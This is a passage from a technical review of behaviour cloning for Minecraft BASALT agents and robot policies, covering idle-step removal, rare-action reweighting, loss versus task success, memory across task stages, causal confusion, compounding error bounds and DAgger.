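People pause while they play, so recordings contain many steps with no key pressed. Both 2019 teams and Obsidian deleted these steps before training. The training code that Milani and colleagues released with their dataset also deletes them, and they cite the original VPT results as their reason.

Deleting idle steps raises the stop key's share of the training data only slightly. If a quarter of the steps in a cave recording were idle, removing them would raise that share from one step in 1,200 to one in 900. Deleting idle steps matters more for agents that stand still, where the rare action that decides the outcome is the first movement after a pause. An agent that does nothing sees almost the same frame again, and if players often paused at such frames, it will probably do nothing again.

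This effect can be large. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a robot arm and drop it in a basket. One was Diffusion Policy, which refines random numbers into a sequence of actions. It succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts when the recordings included the pause before the demonstrator's first movement, while matching models trained with the pause trimmed off succeeded in 34 of 70.

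In Cowling's companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the arm never left its starting position in 106 of 110 attempts after training on the original recordings, compared with 15 of 150 after training on the trimmed ones. The pause can't be the only cause, though. Two models retrained on untrimmed recordings started in 12 of 20 attempts, and brighter light raised starts from 2 in 50 to 16 in 50 for the same untrimmed models. Two other kinds of policy trained on the same untrimmed recordings never froze.

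Some pauses in demonstrations are useful. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) observe that demonstrators often pause just before a difficult movement, such as grasping a glass. They argue that filtering out pauses and small movements needs careful tuning and can make a robot less precise. Instead, they kept the pauses and added a program that detects when the robot is stuck and nudges it back towards its starting position. This raised the success rate by 5 to 10 percentage points on simulated two-armed tasks, and by 15 to 35 points on a real task of plugging in a connector. In the pen task, a player might hold out wheat and wait for a cow to come over, and an agent trained without idle steps would have no example of this waiting.

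### Giving rare actions more weight

A more direct remedy is to multiply each step's loss by a weight that is larger for rare actions:

L_w(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ w(aᵢ) log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

This gives the network more reason to get the stop frames right, but it also changes how often the best policy stops. Take a group of frames that the network can't tell apart, in which players stop with probability p. If stop steps count w times and all others once, the weighted loss is lowest when the policy stops with probability

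q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1 this gives q = p, as in ordinary cloning. With w = 100 and p = 1/1,200, q is 7.7%, so an agent that can't recognise a cave lasts about 13 steps, less than a second. If the frames fully determine the action, so that p is 0 or 1, the weight doesn't change q, so reweighting does the most harm where the network is unsure.

Inside the cave, a weight of 10 raises the stop probability from 1/40 to about 20%, so the agent waits a quarter of a second on average instead of two seconds. But it also makes every small false-stop probability about ten times larger. If 95% of episodes would reach the cave without the weight, only about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, reach it with the weight. An engineer who knows the weight w could undo its effect when the agent acts, by converting the network's stop probability q back into p = q / (q + w(1 − q)). The network would keep whatever it had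 learned from the larger updates, and the agent would stop at roughly the rate players do.

There is little evidence on how well reweighting works in Minecraft. Milani and colleagues report that voggite, the team that placed third in 2022, weighted actions by how often they occurred. The team beat the cloning baseline on every task except the pen, but it also hand-coded how certain actions should change the agent's later behaviour, and nobody measured the effect of the weighting separately. Kanervisto and colleagues tried weighting actions by rarity and discarding samples that contained only common actions. Neither improved their results, though they give no figures.

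Driving has the same imbalance, since most recorded driving is steady cruising. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also gives rarer actions more weight, and the rarest action in its simulated routes is accelerating hard after a light turns green. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found hard braking in about 1.5% of their frames and pulling away from rest in about 2.8%. They gave samples like these up to 15 times the normal weight. They then rescaled all the weights to average 1, because a larger total loss would have acted like a higher learning rate.

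Weighting alone reduced the average error in the three-second predicted path near traffic lights from 0.274 to 0.264 metres. Sudhakar and colleagues also trained the network to identify the light's colour and the stop line's position. With both changes, the share of predicted paths that overran the line at a red light fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. False stops were at 4.0% with the extra training alone, so the weights probably didn't cause that rise. The team didn't measure either kind of mistake with the weights alone. It also tested the network only by comparing its predictions with recordings, without letting it drive.

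Other methods weight steps by how much they advance the task. *SARM* (2025) uses a model's predictions of progress to give each sample a weight between 0 and 1. *TOPReward* (2026) tests a similar idea on six real robot tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Over ten trials per task, the weighted policy completed more of the subtasks than plain cloning on every task. These weights favour useful steps whether or not they are rare. They might still miss a small detail, since a pen with an open gate can look almost as finished as one with a closed gate.

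Another option is to adjust the weights during training. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) describes a method that sets a target loss for each behaviour and adds weight to the behaviours whose loss is furthest above target. If the target for one behaviour is unrealistically low, training concentrates on that behaviour and neglects the rest.

### A low loss and a working agent

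If a few steps decide success but contribute little to the loss, the loss should be a poor guide to which agent works best. The 2019 entries provided early evidence. Kanervisto and colleagues tested their agents at intervals during six training runs, with 200 games at each point. Stopping training at the right moment raised the average reward from 9.5 to 13.1 (38%). That difference was statistically significant, but picking a high and a low point from a long, noisy curve tends to exaggerate the gap. Most neighbouring points didn't differ significantly.

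Near the end of training, their loss averaged 1.505 with a standard deviation of 0.028. The 0.007 difference in the cave example is a quarter of that standard deviation. The comparison is rough, because the task was different and their loss covered ten separate decisions at each step. But it suggests that nobody could tell from a loss curve whether an agent had learned to stop.

Amiranashvili and colleagues found that the agent's reward and its loss on recordings kept out of training both rose. In most machine learning, a rising loss on unseen data is a reason to stop training. They attribute the rising loss to people playing so differently that some players' recordings don't predict what others will do. Their training runs also had nearly identical losses but uneven performance, so they saved eight versions of the agent from each run, played 100 episodes with each and kept the best. Choosing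 a good version therefore required playing the game, even though training by cloning does not.

The robot results are starker. Cowling compared errors on 25 unseen demonstrations with the outcomes of 930 real attempts. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error of all and succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Four copies of another policy, SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, had errors within about 1% of each other, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts. Unseen demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. When Cowling counted only the attempts in which SmolVLA's arm moved, lower error went with higher success, with a rank correlation of −0.81. (A value of −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly opposite.)

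This evidence comes from one task on one arm, tested in dimmer light than the demonstrators had. Part of the comparison between policies is also unfair because the errors cover different lengths of time. But Cowling also cites the earlier robomimic study, in which the version with the lowest loss on unseen data could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best version.

Measuring error only on the steps that matter might predict success better. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, used an AI model to mark the decisive stretches of each demonstration, such as a grasp or an insertion, and measured the policy's error only there. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for the error over whole demonstrations. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation was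 −0.70 with the new measure but +0.90 with the ordinary one, meaning that policies with higher ordinary error tended to succeed more often. Some of the improvement may come from other changes, since the new measure also smooths the predicted actions and allows for small differences in timing.

Even this measure uses recordings in which the demonstrator started moving, so it could easily miss an arm that never starts. Cowling suggests showing the policy the opening frames of each demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. For the cave task, a developer could similarly compute the policy's stop probability on every recorded frame, then calculate how often the agent would reach the cave without stopping first and how soon it would stop once inside.

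## Tasks in several stages and policies with short memory

The right moment to press a key can depend on something that is no longer on the screen. In the waterfall task, the player climbs a mountain, empties a bucket of water to make a waterfall, walks to a spot with a good view and takes a picture of it. A frame that shows only bare mountainside could come from the climb, when the player should keep going up, or from the walk afterwards, when the player should soon turn round and look for the water.

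A policy that receives nothing but that frame can't do both. Its best option is again to mix the players' choices, here weighted by how likely each stage k is given the frame:

π(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) π(a | s, k)

Suppose players spend 40 seconds climbing such a slope before they pour the water and 20 seconds descending it afterward. The best policy then climbs with probability 2/3 and descends with probability 1/3, whether or not the agent has poured the water. To do better, the policy needs an input that differs between the two stages.

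Sometimes the screen shows which stage the task has reached. Minecraft displays the items at hand as a row of icons at the bottom of the picture, and the bucket's icon changes when the bucket is empty. In the small frames that the network receives, this change covers a few pixels, and it doesn't show where the waterfall is. An agent that has turned away from the waterfall needs some record of earlier frames to find it again.

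### Six seconds of history

VPT, the model behind the 2022 baseline, does receive earlier frames. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) gives its window as 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play.

| Task | Average attempt | Share that fits in the window | Share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 60 s | 11% | 4% |
| Waterfall | 84 s | 8% | 2% |
| Pen | 119 s | 5% | 2% |
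| House | 391 s | 2% | 1% |

After the agent shuts a cow in the pen and turns away, the cow drops out of the policy's input window within 6.4 seconds. From then on, the input may contain nothing to indicate that the next animal should be a second cow rather than a sheep.

Ishida, whose team voggite came third in 2022, inspected the baseline's attempts at all four tasks. In the cave task, the baseline explored fairly well but tended to dig when it met an obstacle or a dead end, although the rules forbid digging to find a cave. It was also poor at retracing its steps. In the waterfall task, it emptied the bucket at random places and kept exploring, with no clear pattern of going up or down.

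The baseline did worse in the village. Instead of building a pen, it wandered about and occasionally threw fences onto the ground or against nearby walls. In the house task it ran around and dropped building materials. These descriptions suggest that the plain cloned agent usually built no pen at all, so it failed at the main task and not just at a detail such as the gate. But they are one competitor's impressions, without counts.

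Ishida offers two explanations for the scattered fences. The first is that the agent started from a general model trained on ordinary play, which is mostly exploring. The second is that with 6.4 seconds of history, the agent can't tell whether it should be exploring, building or luring animals, so the recordings give it conflicting examples for similar frames. A test that varied only the length of the history could separate the two explanations, but the thesis doesn't include one.

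### One remembered fact

Voggite's remedy was to have the agent remember only whether it had pressed the "use" button yet. This button pours water and places blocks, so the first press usually marks the end of the search for a site. Ishida calls this press a trigger action. The policy becomes π(a | s, m), where m is 0 until the first press and 1 for the rest of the episode.

- **Waterfall.** After the trigger, a script turns the agent by 180 degrees, walks it backwards for five seconds and ends the episode. The agent therefore moves away in the direction it was facing before, while looking back.
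- **Pen and house.** After the trigger, the program lowers the probability of moving and raises the probability of pressing "use" again, so that the agent stays and builds.
- **Cave.** There is no trigger.

Ishida reports that the agent made a waterfall in many of its runs and built more consistently than the baseline. The contest scores are weaker evidence that the triggers helped. Voggite beat the baseline by 0.66 on the waterfall and 0.24 on the house, but also by 0.64 on the cave, where it used no trigger. Other changes, such as giving rare actions more weight, must explain the gain on the cave and could explain much of the other gains. The two agents scored almost the same on the pen. A switch that discourages walking may be the wrong kind of memory for that task, since a player who builds the fence first still has to walk to fetch the animals.

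The team first tried to find the stages automatically by training a network to sort frames into clusters, so that neighbouring frames usually fell into the same one. Ishida gave this up partly because the cluster depended only on the current frame or a short window, so it could not carry information from one stage to the next. He acknowledges that the triggers and the changes that follow them are hand-coded.

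A network can also learn what information to keep from earlier steps. Obsidian, the team that came second in 2021, used a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next, so an early frame can still affect a much later action. According to Shah and colleagues, this agent learned to stay near the waterfall after placing it and end the episode rather than walk away, which often decided whether an attempt succeeded. Training on longer sequences was particularly helpful for this task.

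This is good evidence that demonstrations can teach an agent to move from one stage to the next without a script. It is weaker evidence about plain cloning, because Obsidian trained with IQ-Learn and let the agent practise in the game. Unlike the 2022 agents, the 2021 agents also received a list of the items they carried, so an empty bucket was easy to detect. The retrospective gives no score for the same agent without its memory.

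### When more history makes a worse agent

Several teams have found that giving an agent a longer history to make up for short memory made it perform the task worse, even though it predicted the demonstrators' actions better.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on pictures that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road it brakes only if the light is already on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. *Causal confusion* is this kind of failure, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. A record of the recent past is full of such accompaniments.

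Their clearest figures come from another team's experiment, in which two networks learned to drive in the video game GTA V. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

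The collision results vary too widely to be strong evidence on their own, but the network that predicted the demonstrators less well drove better on all three measures. de Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in several simple tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, they drew it on the screen as a small number. The agent trained with the number had a lower loss on unseen recordings but won less reward than the agent trained without it.

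Ishida found a case in which the mistake can be read in the program's code. In another chapter, a language model writes driving programs, and a training loop keeps those that best match recorded driving. One program it kept set the target speed to zero whenever the car's current speed was close to zero. This rule matches the recordings well, because a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next fraction of a second, but a car that follows it never starts again after stopping. Adding data from the program's own driving reduced the problem.

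The *copycat problem* is a common form of causal confusion in which the misleading cue is the demonstrator's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car waiting at a red light. If a recording has 1,200 steps and the driver pulls away once, a policy that repeats the previous action is right on every step except the one where the light changes, but it never drives off.

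To measure copying, the researchers trained agents on pairs of consecutive observations in six simulated control tasks. They then trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. An agent that copies its own earlier actions should be easier to predict than the expert, and the cloned agents were easier to predict in all six tasks. For a simulated humanoid, the squared error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the cloned agent. For a running figure called HalfCheetah, it was 0.098 for the expert and 0.030 for the cloned agent. The more predictable an agent's actions were compared with the expert's, the less reward it tended to earn. Some HalfCheetah agents never left their starting position.

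Hiding the past actions from the policy doesn't solve this because, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out, policies commonly learn to recover them from the images. The accuracy of VPT's inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from video, shows how much information about actions images contain.

In a task with several stages, a copycat policy keeps doing what it was already doing, such as climbing or building. This is correct on nearly every recorded frame but wrong when one stage ends and the next begins. The baseline Ishida describes failed differently, by repeatedly switching between exploring and placing things. That looks more like a lack of information about the current stage than like copying, although nobody has run the predictability test on it.

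Both groups proposed remedies. de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that works by comparing rewards in the task or by asking an expert what to do in chosen situations. BASALT has no reward, so a developer there would have to rely on people. Wen and colleagues train an adversary to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to make that prediction fail. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so the policy isn't trained to discard information that the two actions share. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements in a variety of tasks.

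### Longer histories in recent robot policies

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. They find that newer robot policies make too little use of past actions rather than too much. They train the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, and report a threefold improvement for policies with long histories.

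Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that the problem is how few of the possible histories the demonstrations cover, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. In one simulated task, a robot enters the password 1112134 on buttons that change places in every episode, so it must keep track of how many digits it has entered. A policy that received a window of past frames succeeded in 56% of attempts.

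They then trained the same policy to report the number of buttons pressed so far, which is what it needs to remember. Its count became more accurate on unseen demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts, the accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success fell from 56% to 19%. The policy had apparently learned to count from cues that hold only when an expert controls the robot. Adding the right label to the recordings therefore may not fix a memory fault.

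Predicting more actions at a time helped. When the policy predicted 10 future actions at a time, its counting error was 7.2 times as large on its own attempts as on expert recordings, but when it predicted 50, the error was only 2.9 times as large. This is probably because repeating the last action is a good guess for the next step but a poor one for the next 50. The cloned Minecraft agents predict one step at a time, so they don't get this benefit.

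The remedy in *BPP* resembles voggite's triggers. A model trained on images and text picks out the few frames in which something important happened, such as a button press, and the policy receives only those frames from the past. On four real tasks, Mark and colleagues report a success rate 70% higher than the best alternative's. Someone still has to write down which events count for each task. *Workspace Models* (2026) adds that selecting frames this way can be slow enough to cause failures.

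*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that a longer history makes policies worse. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues trained close to 200 policies. In one task, a robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, withdraws, and pushes the block back to the side it came from. With little data, the policies with long windows did badly because they failed at the pushing. When they did return the block, they usually returned it to the correct side. With a normal amount of data and a suitable network design, simply lengthening the window worked. When the robot grasped the object instead of pushing it, half as much data was enough.

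Agarwal and colleagues think earlier teams blamed history for problems caused by small datasets and a poor choice of network. Teams also disagree about freezing part of the network. Torne and colleagues train the image-processing part on short histories and then freeze it. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing contributed to that method's success, while Mark and colleagues found that it made their own policies considerably worse.

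So longer memory doesn't have to hurt, but the memory windows tested are still short for Minecraft. The longest that Agarwal and colleagues tested hold 80 to 92 observations, fewer than VPT's 128, and an average recording of someone building a pen has about 2,400. Their robots also had only one or two things to remember. It is hard to say how many recordings an agent would need to learn to keep track of a half-built pen, the kind of animal inside it and the location of the next cow.

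### Scripts that call learned parts

The winners of both BASALT contests avoided the problem by writing the stages into a *state machine*, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of stages and moves to another when a set condition holds. The program stores the current stage, so the network doesn't need to keep track of it.

KAIROS, the 2021 winner, used two learned parts. One was a navigation policy, cloned from the demonstrations after the team removed every action except movement. The other was the image classifier that also ended its cave attempts, with labels including "inside a cave", "at the top of a mountain" and "open space". A hand-written module estimated the agent's position from its key presses, at 0.216 metres for each step of walking. When the classifier detected an animal, the program marked the place on a map. The map drifted if the agent walked against an obstacle,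 because the module still counted those steps.

Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, list the stages for the pen:

1. Explore with the navigation policy until the classifier detects open space.
2. Build the pen by replaying the key presses of a person who built one in the demonstrations.
3. Walk to the nearest animal on the map, or explore until one appears.
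4. Hold out food to attract animals.
5. Walk back to the pen with the animals following.
6. Move away from the pen, turn round and throw a snowball to end the episode.

These stages cover the gist of the task and some of its finer conditions, but not all of them. The classifier has a single label for pigs, horses, cows, sheep and chickens, and the program heads for the nearest animal, so nothing ensures that it chooses two of the same kind. Food narrows the choice, since chickens follow seeds, but cows and sheep both follow wheat. No step counts the animals or checks that a house is nearby. Like a cloned agent, a state machine can miss a detail, but a reader can find the omission in the program.

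GoUp, the 2022 winner, had a similar design with better parts. According to Milani and colleagues, it moved the agent with a VPT model fine-tuned on the cave recordings, where KAIROS had used a smaller network. An object detector trained on 4,000 labelled images found animals and identified their type, so the program could follow the rule about one kind. Another network looked for flat ground, which a script tested and levelled by digging or placing blocks. For the house, the team wrote fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, and detected straight lines in the image to keep the agent facing the right way.

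### Cloned, engineered, hybrid and human play

KAIROS tested how much each part of its design contributed. Goecks and colleagues compared the full agent, which they call the hybrid, with an "engineered" version that moved at random instead of using the cloned navigation policy. (It kept the learned classifier.) They also included a plain cloned agent and recordings of people. Seven judges made 268 comparisons, drawn from ten videos of each player on each task. These are the TrueSkill ratings, with their standard deviations, for which player best completed the task:

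| | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 ± 1.3 | 24.3 ± 1.2 | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 32.9 ± 1.5 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 23.2 ± 1.6 | 26.5 ± 1.4 | 24.4 ± 1.6 |
| Pen | 21.9 ± 1.9 | 23.6 ± 1.4 | 26.5 ± 1.5 | 33.9 ± 1.7 |
| House | 19.8 ± 1.9 | 25.8 ± 1.7 | 23.8 ± 1.6 | 39.1 ± 2.5 |

The team reports some of these gaps as percentages, but the scale has no meaningful zero, so only the differences can be interpreted. The uncertainty of a difference is roughly √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The engineered agent beat the cloned one by 8.0 ± 2.6 on the waterfall and 6.0 ± 2.5 on the house, so the scripts almost certainly helped there. The gap on the pen was 1.7 ± 2.4, which could be chance. The two agents did equally well on the cave, which has essentially one stage.

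The learned navigation made less difference. The hybrid outscored the engineered agent by 3.4 ± 2.1 on the waterfall and 2.9 ± 2.0 on the pen, but scored 2.0 ± 2.3 lower on the house. Overall, the engineered agent, which moved at random between scripted stages, did about as well as the hybrid, which had learned to navigate from people.

This pattern fits the idea that cloned agents fail because they lose track of stages, but doesn't prove it. The scripts supplied both the order of the stages and the skills, such as placing blocks in a closed ring. The cloned agent was also weak, trained on 40 to 80 demonstrations per task without VPT. It might have failed to build a house even with a signal for when to start.

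People who had read the task description wrote most of the details into the program, including when to pour the water, and that the agent should then walk away and turn round before taking the picture. The shapes of the pen and the house came from demonstrations, but the agent reproduced them by replaying recorded key presses exactly rather than by using a network that had learned to build them.

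On the waterfall task, the hybrid even outscored the human players, by 2.1 ± 2.1, and won 70% of their direct matches. Goecks and colleagues attribute this partly to players who could not or would not do the task as described. The human videos were a random sample of the contest's demonstrations, so the cloned agent had learned from recordings like these.

A replay also repeats the same recorded key presses whatever happens in the game, so if a bump in the ground blocks one step, every later fence lands in the wrong place. Better memory wouldn't fix this, but KAIROS reduced the risk by starting to build only where the classifier detected a flat area of about six by six blocks.

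## Errors that accumulate away from the demonstrations

A cloned network, unlike a replay, can react to a bump in the ground, but only if the recordings show what to do next. If the agent is building a fence along flat grass and turns a few degrees too far at a corner, the next post lands a block out of line. Few players built crooked fences, so the network now relies on frames that look only roughly similar, and its next action is more likely to be wrong. That action may take the agent even further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this *compounding error*. A developer can't see it in the cloning loss, which covers only frames from people's play.

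### Losses that grow with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that, because errors compound, the bound on a cloned agent's total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

Let T be the number of steps in the task. The agent loses one point for every step it spends off course, and the demonstrator loses none. On frames from the demonstrator's play, the agent picks a wrong action with probability ε. Until its first mistake, it has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. In the worst case, the agent never recovers and loses a point at that step and at every later one, which makes T − t + 1 points. Adding this up over all steps gives

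ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

If the error rate ε is only an average over the T steps of an episode, the mistakes may cluster at the beginning, where they add the most to the total loss, which can then reach εT². For an agent that always recovered immediately, the total loss would be only about εT.

The cave task allows three minutes, or 3,600 steps. Suppose the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake at each step. If it always recovered at once, it would spend about 4 steps off course. If it never recovered, it would spend about 2,600 steps off course, or 73% of the episode. (The formula gives about 6,500, more than the whole episode, because it treats a first mistake as equally likely at every step, even when the agent has almost certainly made one already.)

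An agent that never recovers from a mistake could make an average of only one every 36,000 steps, or ten full-length attempts, if it were to lose no more than about 5% of a 3,600-step episode. At the same error rate, it would lose 8% of a full-length pen episode and 18% of a full-length house episode.

Mistakes are usually easier to correct in Minecraft. An agent that steps the wrong way can step back, and one that misplaces a fence can break it and try again, but no agent can undo pressing the key that ends the episode.

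### When longer tasks don't need more recordings

The quadratic bound can't be improved in general, because losses grow that fast in one task with only three states. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an agent trained with the logarithmic cloning loss can avoid this growth under certain conditions.

The argument counts whole episodes instead of steps. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and training chooses among 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. If a candidate would depart from the demonstrator at some point in at least 10% of episodes, the chance that 100 recordings contain no such departure is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Across all the candidates, the chance that any policy this bad fits every recording is below 3%.

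The length of the episode doesn't affect this calculation. The agent has more chances to go wrong in a longer episode, but a longer recording also makes a bad policy easier to detect. A policy that follows the demonstrator throughout 90% of episodes loses at most 10% of the available reward, even if it earns nothing in the rest.

For a demonstrator who never varies, the general result is

shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

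The shortfall is how much less reward the agent earns on average than the demonstrator. R is the most reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recordings. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If each step can earn one point, R equals the number of steps, T, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to T but not to T².

Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, in episodes of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that longer episodes weren't worth more. Episode length made little difference to the walker's performance, and in Beamrider the agents did slightly better in longer episodes. In another task, a network had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and it did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself,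 because longer strings require a more complex policy.

In these tests the demonstrator was a neural network with the same design as the agent, so an exact copy was possible. A BASALT agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and uses the same network at every step, as the theory requires, but a policy with 6.4 seconds of history can't reproduce a player who remembers the whole attempt. If no candidate policy matches the demonstrator, the bound can again depend on length. For a policy trained to make as few mistakes as possible, it then includes R × T times the error rate of the best candidate. Foster and colleagues prove a better bound for the logarithmic loss, with no factor of T, but they measure the mismatch over whole recordings, and it will usually grow as the recordings get longer.

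BASALT's players also differ from each other. When demonstrators vary their actions and every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T² in the worst case. Collecting data while the agent plays doesn't remove this worst case.

### Robot actions that never match exactly

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as joint angles. A network can predict an angle very closely but will almost never match it exactly, so nearly every episode departs from the demonstrator's actions. Counting the episodes without departures is therefore not useful. The outcome depends on whether small departures grow.

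In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a cloned agent's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that quickly settles after a disturbance if left alone. They construct a family of tasks in which the agent's error when it acts for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the lowest error that training can achieve on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

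A simplified example shows where the growth comes from. Let x be the robot's distance from its intended path. Each step multiplies x by either ρ or −ρ, where ρ is slightly above 1, and then adds the robot's correction u:

x′ = ±ρx + u

The demonstrator never leaves the path, so the recordings don't reveal the sign. Near the path, a smooth policy behaves roughly like u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the error by k + ρ or k − ρ. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors is no smaller than ρ in size. With ρ = 1.1, an error of 1 millimetre grows to at least 117 millimetres after 50 steps in one of the two cases. A correction that works in one case makes things worse in the other. (This system would drift even if the robot did nothing. The full proof uses more dimensions to produce the same dilemma in a system that would settle down.)

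The proof covers smooth policies, where a small change in the observation causes only a small change in the action. They also have no memory, and any randomness in their actions is the same everywhere. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions and can't practise in it. Within these limits, the result holds for any training method, including inverse reinforcement learning from recordings alone.

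Simchowitz and colleagues show that relaxing any of the three restrictions on the policy can avoid exponential growth in error in their construction. In their simulation, Diffusion Policy, whose randomness can vary with the situation, did better than plain cloning. Carrying out four or eight predicted actions before taking a new observation helped further, which is another reason to predict several actions at once, besides the improvement in memory that Mark and colleagues found. But in the same simulation, random actions beat every learned policy, because the system settled well by itself. Plain cloning also got worse at the task during training while its error on unseen demonstrations fell. If the system is unstable to begin with, then on some tasks no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

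More varied demonstrations can also help. Even plain cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations around the demonstrator's usual path and the demonstrator's corrections steady the system. A developer might add small random disturbances while people demonstrate, so that the recordings include corrections.

This is how the main assumptions fit the two kinds of agent:

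| Result | Assumption | Minecraft agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | In the worst case, no recovery after a mistake | Rarely true, except for stopping early or lasting damage | True of some mistakes, such as breaking a glass |
| Foster and colleagues | Actions come from a fixed list | True | Usually false |
| Foster and colleagues | The network can represent the demonstrator's policy | Doubtful, because players remember more | Doubtful for the same reason |
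| Foster and colleagues | For the stronger result, the demonstrator never varies | False | Usually false, though one operator may come close |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | The policy is smooth and has no memory | False, because it samples key presses and sees earlier frames | True of simple networks, but not of many newer ones |

None of these results gives the rate at which a BASALT agent's errors accumulate. The exponential result is about continuous actions, so it doesn't show that errors grow exponentially when a Minecraft agent chooses key presses, which are discrete. A person's mouse movements are continuous, but VPT chooses its mouse movements from a fixed list.

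### Conditions that come late or need a recovery

If an agent drifts further from the recordings as it plays, it should miss conditions near the end of a task more often than those near the beginning. Suppose a player starts the fence at step 600 and shuts the gate behind the second animal at step 2,400. If the agent has a 1-in-5,000 chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from, it will reach step 600 without one in 89% of attempts and step 2,400 in 62%. The agent could therefore miss the gate more often than the fence even if it had learned both equally well.

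Some conditions matter only after something has gone wrong, such as when a stray animal gets into the pen. A careful player who never lets in a stray never shows the agent how to remove one, though a clumsy agent may need to do this often. Demonstrations from better players could therefore contain fewer examples of recovering from mistakes.

The rule against harming the village applies from the first step to the last, so an agent that gets lost and wanders among the houses has more time to break something.

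All this is inference from the theory. The contest scores fit it loosely, since the cloned baseline closed less of the gap with human players on longer tasks. But those tasks also have more stages and require more skills, which could explain the lower scores. Ishida observed that the baseline scattered fences instead of building a pen, which suggests that it failed at the start of the task rather than drifting off course partway through.

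An experimenter could separate these explanations by starting the agent at different points in a person's attempt and giving it the history up to that point. If it reliably shuts the gate when a person has built the fence and brought in the animals, but rarely does so after playing from the beginning, its earlier actions probably cause the failure. If it fails from both starting points, it probably hasn't learned to shut the gate.

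### DAgger, or labelling what the agent does

One remedy is to record what people would do in the situations the agent gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the best-known method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

1. The developer trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
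2. The agent plays with this policy, and a program saves the situations it reaches.
3. A person looks at each situation and gives the action they would have taken there. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) puts it, the person decides whether they agree with the agent's action and, if not, what it should have done.
4. The developer adds these labels to the original demonstrations and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
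5. The new policy plays, and the process repeats.

In early rounds, the agent may be so poor that it reaches only useless situations. The expert can therefore share control, as *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes:

π_t = βπ* + (1 − β)π̂_t

At each step, the expert's policy π* chooses the action with probability β, and the agent's current policy π̂_t chooses it otherwise. The developer lowers β over the rounds so that more situations come from the agent's own play. The expert labels every situation, regardless of which policy acted. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the developer can get similar guarantees without retraining from scratch each round by continuing to update the same network with gradient descent on each new batch.

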